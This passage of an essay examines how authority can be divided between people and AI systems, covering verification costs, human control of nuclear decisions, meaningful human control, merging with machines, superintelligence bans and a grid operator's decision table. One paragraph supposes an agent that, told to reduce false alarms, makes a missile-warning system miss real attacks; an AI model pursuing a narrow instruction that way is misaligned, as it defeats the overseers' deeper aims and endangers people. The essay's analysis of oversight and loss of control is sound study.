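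In an interview with Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the psychologist Joshua Greene asked how anyone can delegate something to a flexible machine "without delegating everything". A manager who asks an employee to solve a problem doesn't need to tell them not to murder anyone or spend all the company's money. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler with a slogan about thwacking it on the table. The promotion fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, and many people thought it mocked the country's democracy movement. As Chin and colleagues recount, the company's investigation traced the slogan to an AI tool that had allegedly been asked for a rhyme. The tool apparently did what it was asked to do. Seven people took part in the approval process, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without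 approval.

People can still catch such failures afterwards if the outer loop works. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of 11 for people. Klarna slowed its hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and reducing it when they do worse than what they replaced. They would limit AI to advising on high-level goals, because a bad strategy is much harder to recognise than a bad answer to a customer.

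### Why checking becomes scarce

Dividing authority therefore works only if people can tell whether the machines have met the aims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* compares two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so it falls much more slowly, if at all. The paper uses these costs to sort work into four zones:

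| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The paper recommends a "sandwich" in which people state what they want, machines do the work, and people check the result and accept liability for it. This suits the Safe Industrial Zone. But as machines take on longer tasks, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. Fewer people may be able to check that work, because firms hire fewer trainees and experts help replace themselves by recording their judgement as training data. Using AI to check AI can give false confidence if both miss the same errors.

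The paper warns that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous but does people little good. Suppose machines produce 1,000 units of work and people check 800, making sure they are useful. Each useful unit adds 1 to people's welfare, and each bad one subtracts 1 because it wastes resources and somebody has to repair the damage. If 45% of the unchecked units are useful, the total benefit is 780. Now suppose output grows to 10,000 units but people can check only 1,000. Measured output rises tenfold, but the total benefit falls to 100.

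If 60% of the unchecked work were useful, however, the benefit would rise from 840 to 2,800. So a shortage of checkers doesn't make an economy hollow by itself. A lot depends on how good the unchecked work is, which checkers could judge from a random sample, provided they can recognise good work.

The paper's remedies include making firms pay for the harm their agents cause, keeping cryptographic records of where outputs came from, and training people faster with simulated practice. These would let people check more work, but they would help much less with a decision whose results take 20 years to appear.

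### Decisions that only people may make

Some decisions are so serious that people may want to keep making them themselves, no matter what machines can do. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

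The two governments have been less willing to accept a broader commitment. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* demanded human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons and also over all the systems that command them and carry information about them. The resolution, which isn't legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems.

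Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

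Even a precise rule could leave people with control in name only. If a warning system showed a president that missiles would land in ten minutes and recommended a launch, the president would make the decision but might have no evidence except the machine's. Philosophers have tried to specify what else "meaningful human control" requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

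A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One test is whether it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A missile-warning system that had learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany an attack would have the same fault.

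Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to be present when the machine acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but doesn't have meaningful control.

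AI agents make tracking harder to judge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons but not to more distant ones. For example, an agent told to reduce false alarms could make the warning system so insensitive that it missed real attacks.

The two conditions help more with the drift argument than with the elite argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and their definition doesn't specify whose reasons should count.

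Reserving a decision for a person is worthwhile if that person has independent evidence and enough time. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Governments can give their leaders more time by keeping submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so the leaders don't have to launch on a warning.

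A shared definition would also help. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed one so that the United States and China couldn't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Another option, which is one of the Asilomar AI principles Conn discusses, is for humans to choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems. FC expected that control would drift to machines without anyone choosing it. A company that had to approve each new delegation would at least notice this drift, but it might still approve every one because each looked sensible on its own. An annual review of everything it had delegated would probably be more useful.

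### Merging with the machines

Joy describes Kurzweil's hope that people would become one with robotic technology and gain near-immortality. Hillis liked the idea, and Joy quotes him as saying, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." Someone whose mind ran partly on a computer might be able to follow decisions too complex for an ordinary brain, in which case premise D2 would no longer apply to her.

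In 2023, two American research teams used brain implants to turn paralysed women's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Restoring a lost ability is a much more modest achievement than giving someone the judgement to supervise a power grid.

Even with a better implant, the brain would still be slower than the machine. Suppose the machine part of a merged person makes 1,000 decisions a second and the brain can consider one. If the brain has to approve every decision, the person is as slow as anyone else. If it doesn't, the machine part makes 999 of every 1,000 decisions without review.

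A supporter could reply that the machine part would be as much a part of her as her brain. People don't consciously approve every movement of their hands either, and they don't think their hands control them. That reply is good if the machine part shares her aims and she remains the same person. The philosopher John Searle argued that robots couldn't be conscious. If he was right, someone who gradually replaced her whole brain with machine parts would cease to exist at some point, and a machine would go on making decisions in her name.

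Merging with machines doesn't resolve the elite argument either. If only the rich could afford it, they would gain a further advantage over everyone else. And a company that could update the software in people's heads would have more power over them than any employer has now.

### Refusing to build them

Joy preferred relinquishment, which means giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the effort to give up biological weapons. The United States had abandoned its programme unilaterally, reasoning that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example", but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

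Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify. In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he called for an international agreement and pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Satellites can also find large data centres. Countries in the agreement could use sanctions and export controls to deter anyone who tried to build superintelligence outside it.

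American politicians have begun to take up the idea. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams. In November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China.

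The main difficulty with verification, which Joy had already identified, is that banned work is harder to detect the more it resembles permitted work. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to look inside, so companies would have to reveal some of their secrets. The ban would also have to define superintelligence before anybody had built it. With a limit on ability, inspectors might detect a violation only after training had finished. A limit on compute would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, and Miotti himself thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

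A ban would also mean forgoing benefits such as cures for diseases. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A ten-year pause would then result in 100 million more deaths, equal to 1.25% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so the pause would have to remove between a sixteenth and an eighth of that risk.

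A pause might well achieve this if it gave researchers ten more years to learn how to control such machines, but it might achieve nothing if only the most careful countries obeyed it. A permanent ban is harder to justify because the lost benefits keep growing. By the same calculation, an 80-year ban would have to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. But a narrow ban would still allow many useful systems, such as those that diagnose illness, so the loss could be much smaller.

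Those permitted systems would also leave most of the drift argument intact, since drift doesn't require superintelligence.

### How a grid operator could sort its decisions

Power grid operators have to divide decisions between themselves and their software, whether or not there is a ban. They could sort the decisions by how much time is available, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could undo it.

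| Decision | Time available | Harm from a mistake | Can people undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly adjust a power station's output | Seconds | Small | Yes | Machine |
| Choose which power stations will run tomorrow | Hours | Moderate | Mostly | Both: the machine proposes, an engineer approves |
| Cut off some districts to save the rest of the grid | Seconds | Possible deaths | They can restore power but not lives | Machine, in an order people have set |
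| Change the software's aims or safety limits | Days | High | Only if they notice the mistake | People, with two approvals |
| Close the manual control room | Months | High | Not for years | People |
| Decide what to build over the next 20 years | Months | Very high | Mostly not | People, using the machine's forecasts |

On an ordinary day, the software might make 100,000 small adjustments while people make 40 decisions. The software would make 99.96% of the decisions, but people would still set the aims and could change it.

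The original dilemma returns when the software has to cut off districts. If people foresaw the situation, they have in effect already decided. But suppose their list puts an industrial estate first, and on that day the estate contains a temporary hospital. The software can follow the list and endanger the patients, or depart from it and make a choice nobody authorised. A person would be too slow to intervene. The operator could make such cases rarer by installing batteries that support the grid for 15 minutes, which would give an engineer time to decide. Like a fallback, the batteries would cost money every year.

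The 20-year plan raises the dilemma in a different way, because people have plenty of time but may be unable to judge the machine's advice. If the machine recommends closing eight power stations and no engineer can tell whether that is wise, human approval is only a formality. The plan therefore belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, even though people should control it according to the three tests. The operator needs to ask a fourth question: could anyone tell a good decision from a bad one in time to act on it? The operator could also approve one power station at a time and compare the machine's forecasts with the results every two years. This would create a working control loop, unless the early results looked fine and the mistake appeared only later.

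Delegating even small adjustments to machines can cause trouble once there are enough of them. Engineers can undo any one adjustment within seconds, but if they lost the skill to make the adjustments themselves, that would be as hard to reverse as closing the control room. The operator should therefore decide at each annual review whether to keep delegating them.

The table also doesn't specify which people decide. Anyone who could change the software's aims without someone else's approval could use it to cut off a rebellious district, so the row on changing those aims requires two approvals, including one from outside the company.
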